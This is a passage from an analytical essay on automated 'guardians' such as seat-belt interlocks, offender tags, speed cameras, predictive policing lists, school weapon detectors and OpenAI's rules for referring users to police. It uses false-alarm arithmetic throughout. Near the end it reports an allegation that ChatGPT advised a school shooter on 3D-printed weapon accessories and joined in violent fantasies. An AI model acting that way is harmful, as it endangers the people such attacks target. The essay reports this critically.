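Over the next decade or so, traffic lights, which South Africans still call robots, took over the policeman's decision. By 1928, according to EBSCO's *Traffic signals invented*, signals had timers and sensors. A timer can set whose turn it is, but it can't let an ambulance through or detect that the crossing is empty, and people put up with this loss of judgement.

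The standard scholarly history of traffic signals is the historian McShane's *The origins and globalization of traffic control signals* (1999). Most infrastructure serves its users without chiefly aiming to control them, but McShane argues that traffic signals attempt "strong social control over the most fundamental of human behaviors", moving and keeping still. He adds that the engineers had to control the police as well as drivers and pedestrians.

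Even so, the lights took little moral judgement away from anyone. It seldom matters which stream of traffic goes first, as long as everyone knows which. The driver also has to stop the car himself at a red light, and if he doesn't, punishing him is still up to the police and the courts.

### The car that would not start

The seat-belt interlock was a stopgap. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with air bags. From January 1972, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), it let manufacturers fit a buzzer and a flashing light instead, but drivers silenced them by knotting the belt or by fastening it and tucking it behind the seat. NHTSA then required an interlock on every 1974 model. The engine would start only if the driver was seated and had latched the belt or pulled it out more than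 four inches.

The interlock took the decision to wear a belt away from the driver for his own protection, so it was paternalistic in the strict sense. It was also an odd way to introduce a duty, because no American state yet required anyone to wear a belt. A regulator was using a machine to enforce something the police had never had to enforce.

NHTSA had little evidence that the public would accept the interlock. One early trial, *Evaluation safety belt interlock system*, concluded that most drivers would accept or even welcome a device that clearly reminded them to buckle up, but an interlock also kept the car from starting until they did. NHTSA's own 1973 study of rental cars found belts in use on 56 per cent of trips with an interlock and about 50 per cent with buzzers alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a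 system in their own car.

The interlock did better on the road than that study had suggested. Observers at 138 sites around the country found that 59 per cent of drivers in 1974 cars were wearing a belt, against 28 per cent in 1973 cars with buzzers. In an NHTSA survey of 19 cities, the figures were about 67 and 28 per cent. The gain then shrank as owners disconnected the device or found ways round it. Schneider (1974), *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA to a member of Congress, concerns a constituent who had received a commercial offer for a gadget to defeat the interlock.

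The most detailed study is Appleby and Bintz (1975), *Seat Belt Use-Inducing System Effectiveness*. They fitted new belts, interlocks and counters to thirty cars belonging to the Automobile Club of Southern California, and concealed from the employees who drove them that the counters were recording belt use. These drivers had earlier worn belts on 25 per cent of trips with no device and 51 per cent with a buzzer and light. With the interlock, they wore them on 86 per cent. More than 80 per cent of those who answered a questionnaire said they always wore a belt, whatever the device.

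Appleby and Bintz also watched 34 other employees, whose cars had interlocks from the factory. One cut the shoulder belt from its buckle. Another looped his belt round the door handle, which triggered the switch. An observer in the car park had put his belt use at 59 per cent, but a counter recorded 10 per cent. When the engineers moved the switch to the buckle, his belt use rose to 85 per cent.

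Before the study ended, the researchers switched off the devices in 21 of the test cars and kept counting. Belt use fell to 49 per cent, still about twice the original figure. This is one of the few measurements that bear on the conjecture, found in Tocqueville and Kerr, that people lose good habits when something else looks after them. In these cars the habit partly persisted without the device. But there were few drivers, the counting lasted at most three weeks, and the custom-fitted belts may have been more comfortable than the old ones. The Transportation Research Board takes the opposite view of the country as a whole, arguing that so many motorists defeated the interlock that they never formed the habit.

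It may also matter that the interlock made the driver fasten the belt himself. Some later cars had a shoulder belt that moved into place automatically and a lap belt that people had to fasten by hand. In one early version, few people fastened the lap belt, partly because they forgot, and without it they could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. That is closer to what Tocqueville feared, though we can't tell from this how many of them would have fastened an ordinary belt.

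Members of Congress heard about the interlock mostly through constituents' letters. Time's *SAFETY*, a report on the debate, attributes the House's 339 to 49 vote against the device to the letters' "volume and vehemence". When Congress completed the repeal that October, Time (1974) predicted that historians would be amazed by "the fury aroused in the American people by loud buzzing sounds".

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-492* (1974) forbade regulators to require an interlock or a continuous buzzer, or even to accept one as a way of meeting a safety standard. The Act also made it illegal for dealers and repair shops to disable safety equipment, but let them disable these two devices. President Ford signed it. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), he called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". He also urged everyone to wear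 a belt and to keep to the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which he credited with saving lives and fuel. He evidently did not think the government should leave road safety to each driver. Ford did not give this reason, but a speeding driver endangers other people, which would justify treating the speed limit differently from the interlock.

NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test on rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the eight-second version wore their belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those with no reminder. Automotive Fleet's *Seat belt usage down* reported that overall belt use was about 20 per cent after the repeal, lower than in earlier years.

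From the mid-1980s the states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, and police officers enforced them. By 2002 three-quarters of Americans wore belts, which the Transportation Research Board credits mostly to these laws. Americans had earlier rejected a machine that forced them to buckle up, but their later obedience to the laws does not show that they had objected only to the machine. In a 1978 survey, the public preferred automatic protection by two to one over forcing people to buckle up, whether by machine or by law. Belts had also become more comfortable by the time the laws spread, and the car industry lobbied hard for the laws.

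Congress softened the ban in 2012. The notes in the United States Code (2013) show that a standard previously could not "require or allow" an interlock. Under the United States Code's *Nonuse of safety belts*, regulators still may not require one. Researchers for American insurers have since tested a gearshift-locking version on 32 volunteers who admitted that they did not always buckle up. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that the researchers think it could work if manufacturers brought it back.

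### From the "mobile conscience" to the ankle tag

Electronic monitoring of offenders began in the 1960s as a way to keep them out of prison. The twin brothers Ralph and Robert Schwitzgebel, who later took the surname Gable, worked on it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Ralph was at Harvard. Robert writes in his memoir of the project, *Looking back* (Gable, 2011), that his brother had the idea after watching *West Side Story*, because a warning about the gang fight might have saved the hero's life. Robert had taken a class with B. F. Skinner, and the brothers hoped to reward good behaviour more than punish bad.

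Each volunteer carried a transceiver and a battery pack, which together weighed about a kilogram. As he walked through a few blocks of the city, fixed stations picked up his signal and passed his position to a lighted map in the laboratory. The brothers used surplus missile-tracking equipment, whose control panel had buttons marked "Search", "Track" and "Destroy". The young offenders particularly enjoyed pressing "Destroy" while someone was being tracked. (The researchers had disconnected it.)

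The machine only tracked where somebody was. A therapist or parole officer was meant to watch the map and decide when to send tones, for instance to praise a man for reaching work on time or to remind him to go home if he was in a rough district at two in the morning. The system would have replaced imprisonment and some of a parole officer's visits.

*Issues in the Use of an Electronic Rehabilitation System with Chronic Recidivists* (Schwitzgebel) describes an early trial with sixteen people, ranging from a man with over a hundred arrests to a young businessman with no record. Some of them carried a pager or had a researcher with them instead of the tracking equipment. Seven lasted five days, four lasted ten, and two lasted more than 35, one of them 167. Schwitzgebel concluded that most did not readily adapt, and Robert recalls that some disliked carrying a "mobile conscience". The trial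 measured how long people would tolerate being watched, and could not show whether watching them reduced crime.

Schwitzgebel openly compared this kind of supervision to a parent's. Parents first restrain a small child physically. Later the child remembers what they have forbidden, and eventually he adopts their standards as his own. A child cannot learn to walk without falling, but a parent makes sure he does not start at the top of the stairs. Schwitzgebel thought a monitored offender should similarly have some room to fail, and that supervision should decrease as he learned to control himself. Kant used almost the same point about falling to argue against guardians, though the supervision Schwitzgebel proposed was at least meant to become unnecessary.

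He argued that nobody should use the system without clear evidence that the benefit lasted after the equipment came off, and that it should record only behaviour related to the original offence, such as a car thief's speed of travel. He was also worried about parole rules that nobody could keep, such as those against alcohol, gambling and "vicious habits". These rules were bearable because officers were too busy to notice violations or overlooked them. A machine that detected every violation would make the rules as harsh in practice as they were on paper, without anyone having decided that they should be.

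Few people welcomed the work on monitoring. The government journal *Federal Probation* returned a manuscript with a note that it did not want "material of this type". An editor at *Psychology Today* gave Robert's 1969 article the title "Belt from Big Brother". According to Gable, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe later wrote that Ralph had spent years seeking money to study how such monitoring might be abused, and that almost every organisation he approached had refused.

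Joseph Meyer, an engineer at the US Defense Department, proposed a much larger scheme that involved no therapist. In *Crime Deterrent Transponder System* (1971), he suggested that every convicted person carry a radio transponder after release and that a computer track them all. *News Scope* (1971), in the trade magazine Electronic Design, describes the wearers as parolees and defendants on bail, who would have to consent as a condition of release. If a transponder "disappeared", the system would search for it and then notify the police automatically, so a machine would have made the important decision of when to send the police after someone.

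Meyer claimed that after a crime a quick check would show "at least who was not involved". The brothers' system offered parolees the same protection against false accusations, which would help an innocent wearer who was across town. But the same check gives the police a list of wearers who were nearby, and it doesn't help them find a culprit who has never worn a transponder. The wearers' consent is also doubtful, especially when a defendant on bail, who has not been convicted, would otherwise await trial in jail.

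Tagging as courts now use it dates from 1983, when Jack Love, a judge in New Mexico, sentenced three offenders to a home curfew. Each wore an ankle transmitter the size of a cigarette packet, which sent a signal every sixty seconds to a receiver on the telephone line. The receiver passed the signal to a central computer. Within six years American authorities were using hundreds of these units. Three offenders were too few to show whether tagging prevents crime, but a large Florida study published in 2010 found that tagged offenders were about 31 per cent less likely to fail under supervision than similar offenders without a tag.

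Robert, however, regrets what became of the idea. He says that most tagging only records broken rules, with almost none of the rewards he and his brother had planned, and that it has "turned homes into prisons". The Nation's *Why Everyone Should Care About Mass E-carceration* quotes the writer Michelle Alexander, who calls tagging an "open-air digital prison" and says that limits on movement can make people lose their jobs or keep them from their children. Ralph argued that tagging should be compared with a cell, where people lose far more. That is a good defence of tagging people who would otherwise be locked up, but not of tagging those whom a court would have released without a tag.

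### Cameras that send the bill

Speed and red-light cameras took over work that officers had done with patrol cars and radar guns. The camera records that a car exceeded a set speed or crossed the line after the light turned red. In many places a person checks the photograph before a fine is sent. The owner usually finds out when the fine arrives by post, and can contest it.

In 2010 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical and public health research, published the best-known review of speed cameras, by Wilson and colleagues. It covers 35 studies. Near the cameras, crashes fell by 8 to 49 per cent, and crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11 to 44 per cent. The studies consistently found reductions, but the reviewers judged their quality moderate at best. Authorities also tend to put cameras where there has recently been a run of crashes, and some of those places would have had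 fewer crashes anyway.

Red-light cameras have a more mixed record. A 2020 review of 38 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, a social policy research network, found about a fifth fewer injury crashes and a quarter fewer right-angle collisions, but about a fifth more rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions probably rose because drivers brake sharply to avoid a fine. In November 2010, voters in Houston, Texas, chose to remove their city's cameras.

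### Why the lights stayed and the interlock went

People may accept a machine because they benefit when it restrains others, because they can see what it does, because they can disobey it when they must, or because it burdens somebody else.

| | Traffic light | Interlock | Tag | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from other people's restraint | Safe passage at the next crossing | Very little | Little for the wearer, possibly less crime for others | Safer roads, if it works |
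| Visibility | Obvious to everyone | Obvious to the driver on every trip | Obvious to the wearer, often hidden from others | Often unnoticed until the fine comes |
| Disobedience on the spot | Possible | Impossible without tampering | Possible | Possible |
| Who bears the burden | Every road user in turn | Anyone driving a new car | Offenders and some defendants | Drivers who break the rule |

Mutual benefit explains the difference between the lights and the interlock well. A driver who waits at a red light benefits a minute later when the cross traffic waits for him, but he gains hardly anything when a stranger buckles up. Mutual benefit doesn't explain why tags spread, since their wearers gain little from other people's tags, or why cameras lost the vote in Houston, since they offer much the same benefit as traffic lights.

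Visibility explains less. The interlock was highly conspicuous, and that was part of the complaint. What people could see may matter more than how much they could see. At a crossing, each driver sees that others are waiting too, while the interlock showed a driver only that his own car would not start.

The chance to disobey seems a more promising explanation, because the interlock was the only one of the four that physically prevented anything, while the others leave people to obey or take the consequences. Many owners got round the interlock, but they had to plan ahead, and a driver who only wanted to move his car a few yards still had to buckle up. However, every American state now has a law requiring some convicted drunk drivers to blow into a device before their car will start. That device also physically prevents the act, and it has not provoked a comparable revolt.

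It burdens convicted offenders, as tagging mostly does. In 1974 the interlock annoyed new-car buyers across the country, and they wrote to Congress. People on parole are fewer and less popular, and in many states they cannot vote. The most likely explanation therefore combines two of those above, that people accept a machine that restrains them if they benefit when it restrains others, and that they readily accept one that restrains only others. Speed cameras fall in between, because many drivers who approve of speed limits expect to break one occasionally.

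Four cases are too few to settle this, and the speed at which the machines were introduced fits them about as well. Cleveland began with one crossing and Judge Love with three offenders, but NHTSA put the interlock into every new car in the country at once. The Transportation Research Board blames the interlock's failure largely on this haste and the lack of proper trials.

If the burden matters as much as it seems to, public acceptance is weak evidence that a machine guardian is fair, because the people easiest to put under one are those whose complaints count least. Schwitzgebel foresaw that officials might want to monitor suspected gang members, Communists or government employees. He also feared that they might lock people up for minor violations so that they could release them under surveillance. He suggested limiting the number of parolees who could wear the equipment and requiring at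 least two independent organisations to agree on each parolee.

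## Can a machine tell who is about to do harm?

A guardian that prevents killings has to identify people before they kill anyone, whereas a speed camera records something that has already happened. Would-be killers are so rare that even a very good detector will mostly flag people who were not going to kill anyone.

Suppose 50 people in a city of a million are about to try to kill someone. Detector A catches 70 per cent of them, the same share as Sheckley's first watchbirds, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other residents. Detector B catches 98 per cent but wrongly flags one in 1,000.

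| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged | 35 | 49 |
| Attackers missed | 15 | 1 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Attackers as a share of everyone flagged | about 26% | under 5% |

Detector B correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people. Yet about 19 in every 20 people it flags are innocent, because it wrongly flags about 1,000 of the city's 999,950 innocent people and there are only 50 attackers.

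In general, let *p* be the share of people who are about to attack, *s* the share of attackers the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are attackers is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *f* matters much more than *s*. Halving detector B's false alarms would nearly double the share of flagged people who are attackers, while catching the one attacker it misses would hardly change it.

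Replacing detector A with detector B stops 14 more attackers and flags about 900 more innocent people, or roughly 64 for each extra attacker. The learning circuits in Sheckley's story were meant to make the same trade-off, but the official estimate included only the murders. The number of false alarms per extra attacker stopped rises steeply as the harm becomes rarer. If the city had one attacker instead of 50, it would be about 3,200.

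Courts have never set a percentage for how sure the police must be before they act. In a survey published in 1982, American judges on average put the "reasonable suspicion" needed to stop someone briefly at about 30 per cent certainty, and the "probable cause" needed for an arrest at about 45 per cent. By that standard, a flag from detector A would fall just short of justifying a stop, and a flag from detector B would fall far short.

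### Five hundred tickets in an hour

The arithmetic works only if everybody agrees which flags are mistakes. A programmer has to decide that in advance, and even a simple law can be interpreted in different ways. In an experiment presented in 2013 as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, the West Point engineer Lisa Shay and three colleagues, including the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit.

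The programmers were third-year computer science students, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each had two weeks to write a program that would count speeding violations and issue mock tickets, using a record of a Toyota Prius's speeds on a real commute and a list of the speed limits along the route. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, adds that the students did not collaborate.

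*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer 2023) describes an experiment in which three groups wrote programs to issue speeding tickets. One group was told to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The programs were applied to a 66-minute drive in which the driver rarely exceeded the limit of 55 miles an hour, and never by more than ten. The "letter" group issued 498 tickets and the "intent" group issued one. Individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

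Much of the gap came from how the programmers chose to count offences. An officer with a radar gun takes one reading, but the car's computer took readings throughout the journey. If it took one every second, a driver who held 57 for five minutes might have committed one offence or three hundred. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow any tolerance. On hills, the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. Most of the students told the researchers that they would not want such programs to monitor their own driving.

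The 498 tickets are weaker evidence against automation than they seem. The students had no legal training, and a legislature could settle the main question in one sentence, for instance by treating any continuous stretch above the limit as one offence. The checked specification narrowed the spread of results but did not eliminate it. Part of the problem was therefore that students made the choices because nobody with authority had done so.

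Adding a lawyer to the team may not be enough. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn a passage of the American bankruptcy code into a program that tells users how the law applies to them. Six of the teams paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even these teams mostly wrote programs that gave wrong advice and made the law stricter than it is. More worrying than the errors, the participants did not notice them.

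In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue from the speeding experiment that anyone who automates one stage of law enforcement (surveillance, analysis or action) should keep another slow and human. For example, a person should review what cameras flag, or hear appeals against fines that software issues. They reason that legislators probably wrote most laws assuming that enforcement would take time and money. Drivers could tolerate the police presence on the experiment's commuting route, which was at most two cars on any given day, but few would accept 500 tickets an hour.

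Inefficient enforcement spares some drivers, but only by luck. An officer's decision to let a driver go can depend on the driver's race as easily as on his reasons for hurrying, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation could reduce that kind of abuse. A fixed tolerance written into the law would be fairer than luck or an officer's discretion. But nobody can list in advance every good excuse or every way a sensor can be wrong. In one of their examples, a robotic car slides through a stop sign on snow but records that it stopped, because its wheels had stopped turning. Only a person who reviews the case afterwards can correct that error.

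Murder is much harder to define than speeding. Developers today would probably train software on examples of dangerous and harmless behaviour instead of writing a definition, as Sheckley's engineer did. Whoever labelled the examples would then face the same choices as Shay's students. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a boy who writes a violent story for homework counts as dangerous.

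### Chicago's list

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department used a model to pick out the 426 people it rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The department gave this Strategic Subjects List to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before anything happened. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and examined the city's homicide trend.

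Saunders and colleagues found that being on the list did not affect people's chances of becoming victims of a shooting or homicide, and that the city's homicide trend did not change. But the police were more likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects after a shooting. One of the evaluators, in a commentary that the AI Incident Database reproduces, writes that the police never provided the preventive services they had promised, and increased surveillance and arrests instead.

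The commentary also contains the figure that does the list most damage. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago between March 2013 and March 2014, only three were on it. Yet the model was far better than guesswork. If the police had drawn 426 names at random from the city's 2.7 million residents, they would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including even one victim. The list included nearly fifty times as many victims as a random draw would on average. All the same, 423 of the 426 people on it were not murdered that year. The model could be informative and still be wrong about nearly everyone because murder is rare even among the people most exposed to it. (Three victims are too few for a precise estimate, and gun violence includes more than murder.)

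The Chicago Police Department (2016) correctly replied that RAND had tested how the predictions were used, not whether they were valid. It also said that it had moved on to a fifth version, more than three times as accurate, and that the model never used race, gender, ethnicity or geography. But a list that named three times as many of the 405 murder victims would still have missed 396. Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. The department abandoned the programme in November 2019, and the city's inspector general then criticised the scores as unreliable and objected that the model could count arrests that had not led to a conviction.

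Leaving race out of a model does not ensure that its mistakes affect racial groups equally. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied a commercial score that American courts used to predict reoffending. As Beyer recounts, it found that the score flagged black defendants as future offenders almost twice as often as white ones. This comparison covered only people who did not go on to reoffend. The company behind the score replied that a high score meant the same for both groups, because about the same proportion of high-scoring defendants in each group reoffended.

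Both sides could be right. Suppose 500 people will reoffend in one group of 1,000, and 200 in another group of the same size. A score flags 60 per cent of the future offenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 harmless people in the first group, or 40 per cent, and only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10 per cent. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can wrongly flag the same share of harmless people in each group, miss the same share of future offenders, and also be equally reliable about the people it flags. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness to give up. The figures for reoffending are also doubtful, since they usually count new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

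### A British study of murderers

The Chicago list mixed possible victims with possible attackers, but a British project looked specifically for people who might kill. The civil liberties group Statewatch disclosed it in April 2025. According to Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, the prime minister's office commissioned the Homicide Prediction Project, and the Ministry of Justice ran it with the Home Office, Greater Manchester Police and the Metropolitan Police. Someone had already asked the ministry about the project's purpose in September 2023, and *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023) is its reply.

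The ministry described the work more modestly than Statewatch did. Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025) quotes the ministry as calling the project a study to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide". Statewatch's *Media coverage* notes that the ministry had renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment" by the time the Guardian reported on it. Officials said the project was only research, meant to improve understanding of the risks posed by people on probation. The Guardian reported claims that the data included victims of crime, but officials insisted they had used data only on people with at least one conviction.

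The data-sharing agreement covered up to 500,000 people, according to SAN's *UK developing ‘predictive tool’ to determine if someone will become a killer*. England and Wales have fewer than 600 homicides a year. Even if a different person in the data committed each one, only about one in 800 would kill in a given year.

A model could do better by concentrating on the people at highest risk. Suppose it found 5,000 people who were twenty times as likely to kill as the average person in the data. That would be an impressive result for such a rare crime, but only about 125 of the 5,000 would kill in a given year. A probation officer could reasonably use such a score to decide whom to see more often. The score would not justify locking anyone up, and telling an employer or a landlord about it would be hard to justify.

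SAN also reports that critics object that data from a biased justice system will count most heavily against poor people and minorities. The ministry can answer that probation officers already judge how dangerous people are, and that studying the evidence may improve their judgement. That reply is fair as long as the project remains a study. But Chicago's police also described their list as a way to offer help, and some commanders apparently treated it as a list of suspects.

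### Weapons and threats in schools

Finding a gun should be easier than finding a future killer, because the gun already exists and a camera can photograph it. Many American schools now use software that searches camera footage for weapons. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had put a crumpled, empty Doritos bag in his pocket. Software from a company called Omnilert flagged a possible gun.

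The school district's safety staff looked at the alert and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with their guns drawn, made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. Omnilert said its process had worked as intended, because its purpose was to show people a possible threat quickly.

The company had a point, because the software made an ordinary mistake and a person caught it. But the review did not protect Allen, because the principal could call the police without waiting for the reviewer. Human review protects people only if nobody can send armed officers until the reviewer has finished, and every minute of that delay would matter if the gun were real.

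The same company's software had missed a real gun nine months earlier. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed another student in the cafeteria and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert's system, but the district said the gunman was too far from the cameras for it to recognise the weapon.

In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, brought a seven-inch knife past a school's walk-through scanner, made by Evolv, and stabbed another student. The school then made its scanners more sensitive so that they would miss fewer weapons, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which in 2024 accused Evolv of exaggerating what its products could detect. The school had in effect exchanged detector A for detector B. The extra alarms probably did less harm than the one in Baltimore County, because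 after a false alarm at the door somebody usually just opens a bag.

Other software scans what pupils write. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, checks school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be false alarms. Homework triggered over 200 of these. This is a good record compared with the invented detectors, since more than a third of the alerts deserved attention, but an alert can deserve attention even if the pupil is nowhere near attacking anyone.

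Lawrence's alerts mostly took somebody a few minutes to read. In Tennessee, friends teased a 13-year-old girl by calling her Mexican, and the software flagged her after she replied in a chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. According to the Associated Press, the police arrested her the same morning. She spent the night in a cell, and a court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks. The software could not tell a joke from a threat. The adults who read the message could have, but state law requires schools to report threats of mass violence, which left little room for anyone to decide that she was joking. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment.

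### Drones against gunmen

All these systems leave any use of force to the police. In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing something closer to a watchbird. The company makes Tasers, weapons that disable people with an electric shock. Its founder, Rick Smith, proposed putting small Taser-armed drones in schools to disable a gunman within sixty seconds. He promised that a human operator would decide when to fire.

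A few weeks before the announcement, Axon's ethics board of outside experts had voted eight to four against even a limited trial of Taser drones with police forces. The school plan went well beyond that trial, and the board had not reviewed it properly. Within days of the announcement, nine of the twelve members resigned and Axon paused the project. The nine objected that the drones would require constant surveillance of schools and had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings.

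Smith's strongest argument was about speed. In Uvalde the police waited more than an hour before they confronted the gunman, and a drone in the corridor could do so without that delay. His promise of a human operator also answers part of the objection to the watchbirds. But the operator would have sixty seconds and a video feed to distinguish the gunman from a plain-clothes officer, or from a pupil who has just picked up the gun. The board's worry about surveillance is harder to answer, because the cameras would watch every child every day, though most schools will never have a shooting.

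A Texas company, Campus Guardian Angel, has since brought a similar idea to schools. Its drones are stored in boxes at the school. When someone raises the alarm, pilots in Austin fly them at the attacker and can distract him with lights and sirens, spray him with a pepper irritant or ram him. In 2025 Florida's legislature set aside more than half a million dollars for trials in three school districts. The company says a drone can reach a gunman within seconds, but the main evidence for this comes from demonstrations.

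These drones avoid most of the detection problem, since no software decides who the attacker is. A teacher who has heard shots presses a button, and a pilot looks at the pictures. False alarms will come from people instead, including hoaxers. A pilot who sees pupils running but nobody shooting can turn back, as the officers called to Kenwood High School could have done.

### When OpenAI calls the police

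Companies that run chatbots have had to decide when a user's messages justify a call to the police. OpenAI's software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence and passes what it finds to human reviewers, who can alert the authorities, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer people who threatened others to the police but was not then referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. This policy is close to Mill's distinction between preventing harm to others and paternalism.

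Two months earlier, the software had flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some wanted to, but the company's leaders decided against it and banned her account. On 10 February 2026, police believe, she shot her mother and a sibling at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, five of them children, and herself.

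OpenAI said that the messages had not met its threshold, which CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company added that it tries not to report people too readily, to protect users' privacy and because a police visit can be distressing.

The decision looks worse now than it may have in June 2025. Novelists, gamers and angry teenagers all describe shootings to chatbots. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. If it had reported one innocent user in 100,000 (an invented rate), the police would have received 8,000 false reports, and a police visit can endanger a frightened person with a record of mental illness. But the employees were judging a user the software had already flagged, and several of those who read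 her messages were alarmed.

After the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the company then wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that OpenAI had already revised its criteria for police referrals in the preceding months and would now refer Van Rootselaar's first account. Mental health and behavioural experts help review difficult cases, and the criteria are more flexible when a user does not mention a target, a method or a time. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police. It also promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, because it had discovered that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan.

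The new criteria move OpenAI from something like detector A towards something like detector B. A named target and a date are good evidence that a threat is real, and a company that stops requiring them will catch more attackers but also report more people who were only talking. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many harmless users the company reports and what the police do when they visit those users.

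A report also might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to Israel National News, the police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. Similarly, in a well-known Californian case, a student told his therapist in 1969 that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the student, found him rational and let him go. He killed her two months later. The state's supreme court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. But OpenAI's reviewers did not know the shooter as a therapist knows a patient, and they had only what she had typed to go on.

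Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that the company failed to warn the police and never delivered the reforms it promised. Days later, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the criminal law to ensure accountability for artificial intelligence, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

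*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, November 2026) describes a further media report, which alleges that ChatGPT advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If this is true, the debate about the police has concentrated on the harder question, because a chatbot can refuse to help with weapon parts without knowing whether the person asking is dangerous. If it refuses a harmless hobbyist, he loses some advice but does not get a visit from the police.

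### When false alarms are worth it

A defender of these systems can accept all the arithmetic and still prefer detector B, because a system that is wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm can still be worth having if the harm is terrible and the response is mild. Smoke alarms mostly go off because of harmless things like burnt toast, and people keep them because a false alarm wastes a minute and a missed fire can kill a family. Airport scanners stop thousands of passengers for every weapon they find, but few travellers want to abolish them.

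Human review makes the argument stronger. Suppose a person examines everyone detector B flags, and clears 95 per cent of the innocent people and 10 per cent of the attackers. About 44 attackers and 50 innocent people remain flagged. Detector A, without a reviewer, would have found 35 attackers and flagged 100 innocent people. The sensitive detector with a reviewer therefore does better on both counts. This is a good reason not to condemn a detector just because a low proportion of its alarms are true.

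The reply depends on two conditions. First, the response has to be mild for the person who receives it, whatever the people who send it intend. Opening a bag or having a school counsellor talk to a student is mild, but a night in a cell is not, and neither is an officer pointing a gun at a boy who has been eating crisps. Second, the response has to be strong enough to work, and a mild one may not be. OpenAI's ban had little effect on Van Rootselaar, who opened another account.

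The reviewer also needs enough information to tell attackers from innocent people. OpenAI's staff had the messages, and the police knew about the visits and the guns. Someone with both sets of facts might have seen more cause for alarm than either group did. But giving reviewers both would mean linking private conversations with police and medical records for large numbers of people, the kind of data-sharing Statewatch objected to in the British project. A check accurate enough to spare most innocent people a visit may therefore require more surveillance of all of them.

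Months before an attack, a reviewer has time to consider the case carefully and respond gently, but the evidence is weak because the attacker may not have decided anything yet. When a man raises a gun, the evidence is almost conclusive, but only immediate force can stop him. Sheckley's first watchbird acts at that late stage, when any bystander could have seen that Dinelli was dangerous.

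## Who is responsible when a machine makes the protective decision?

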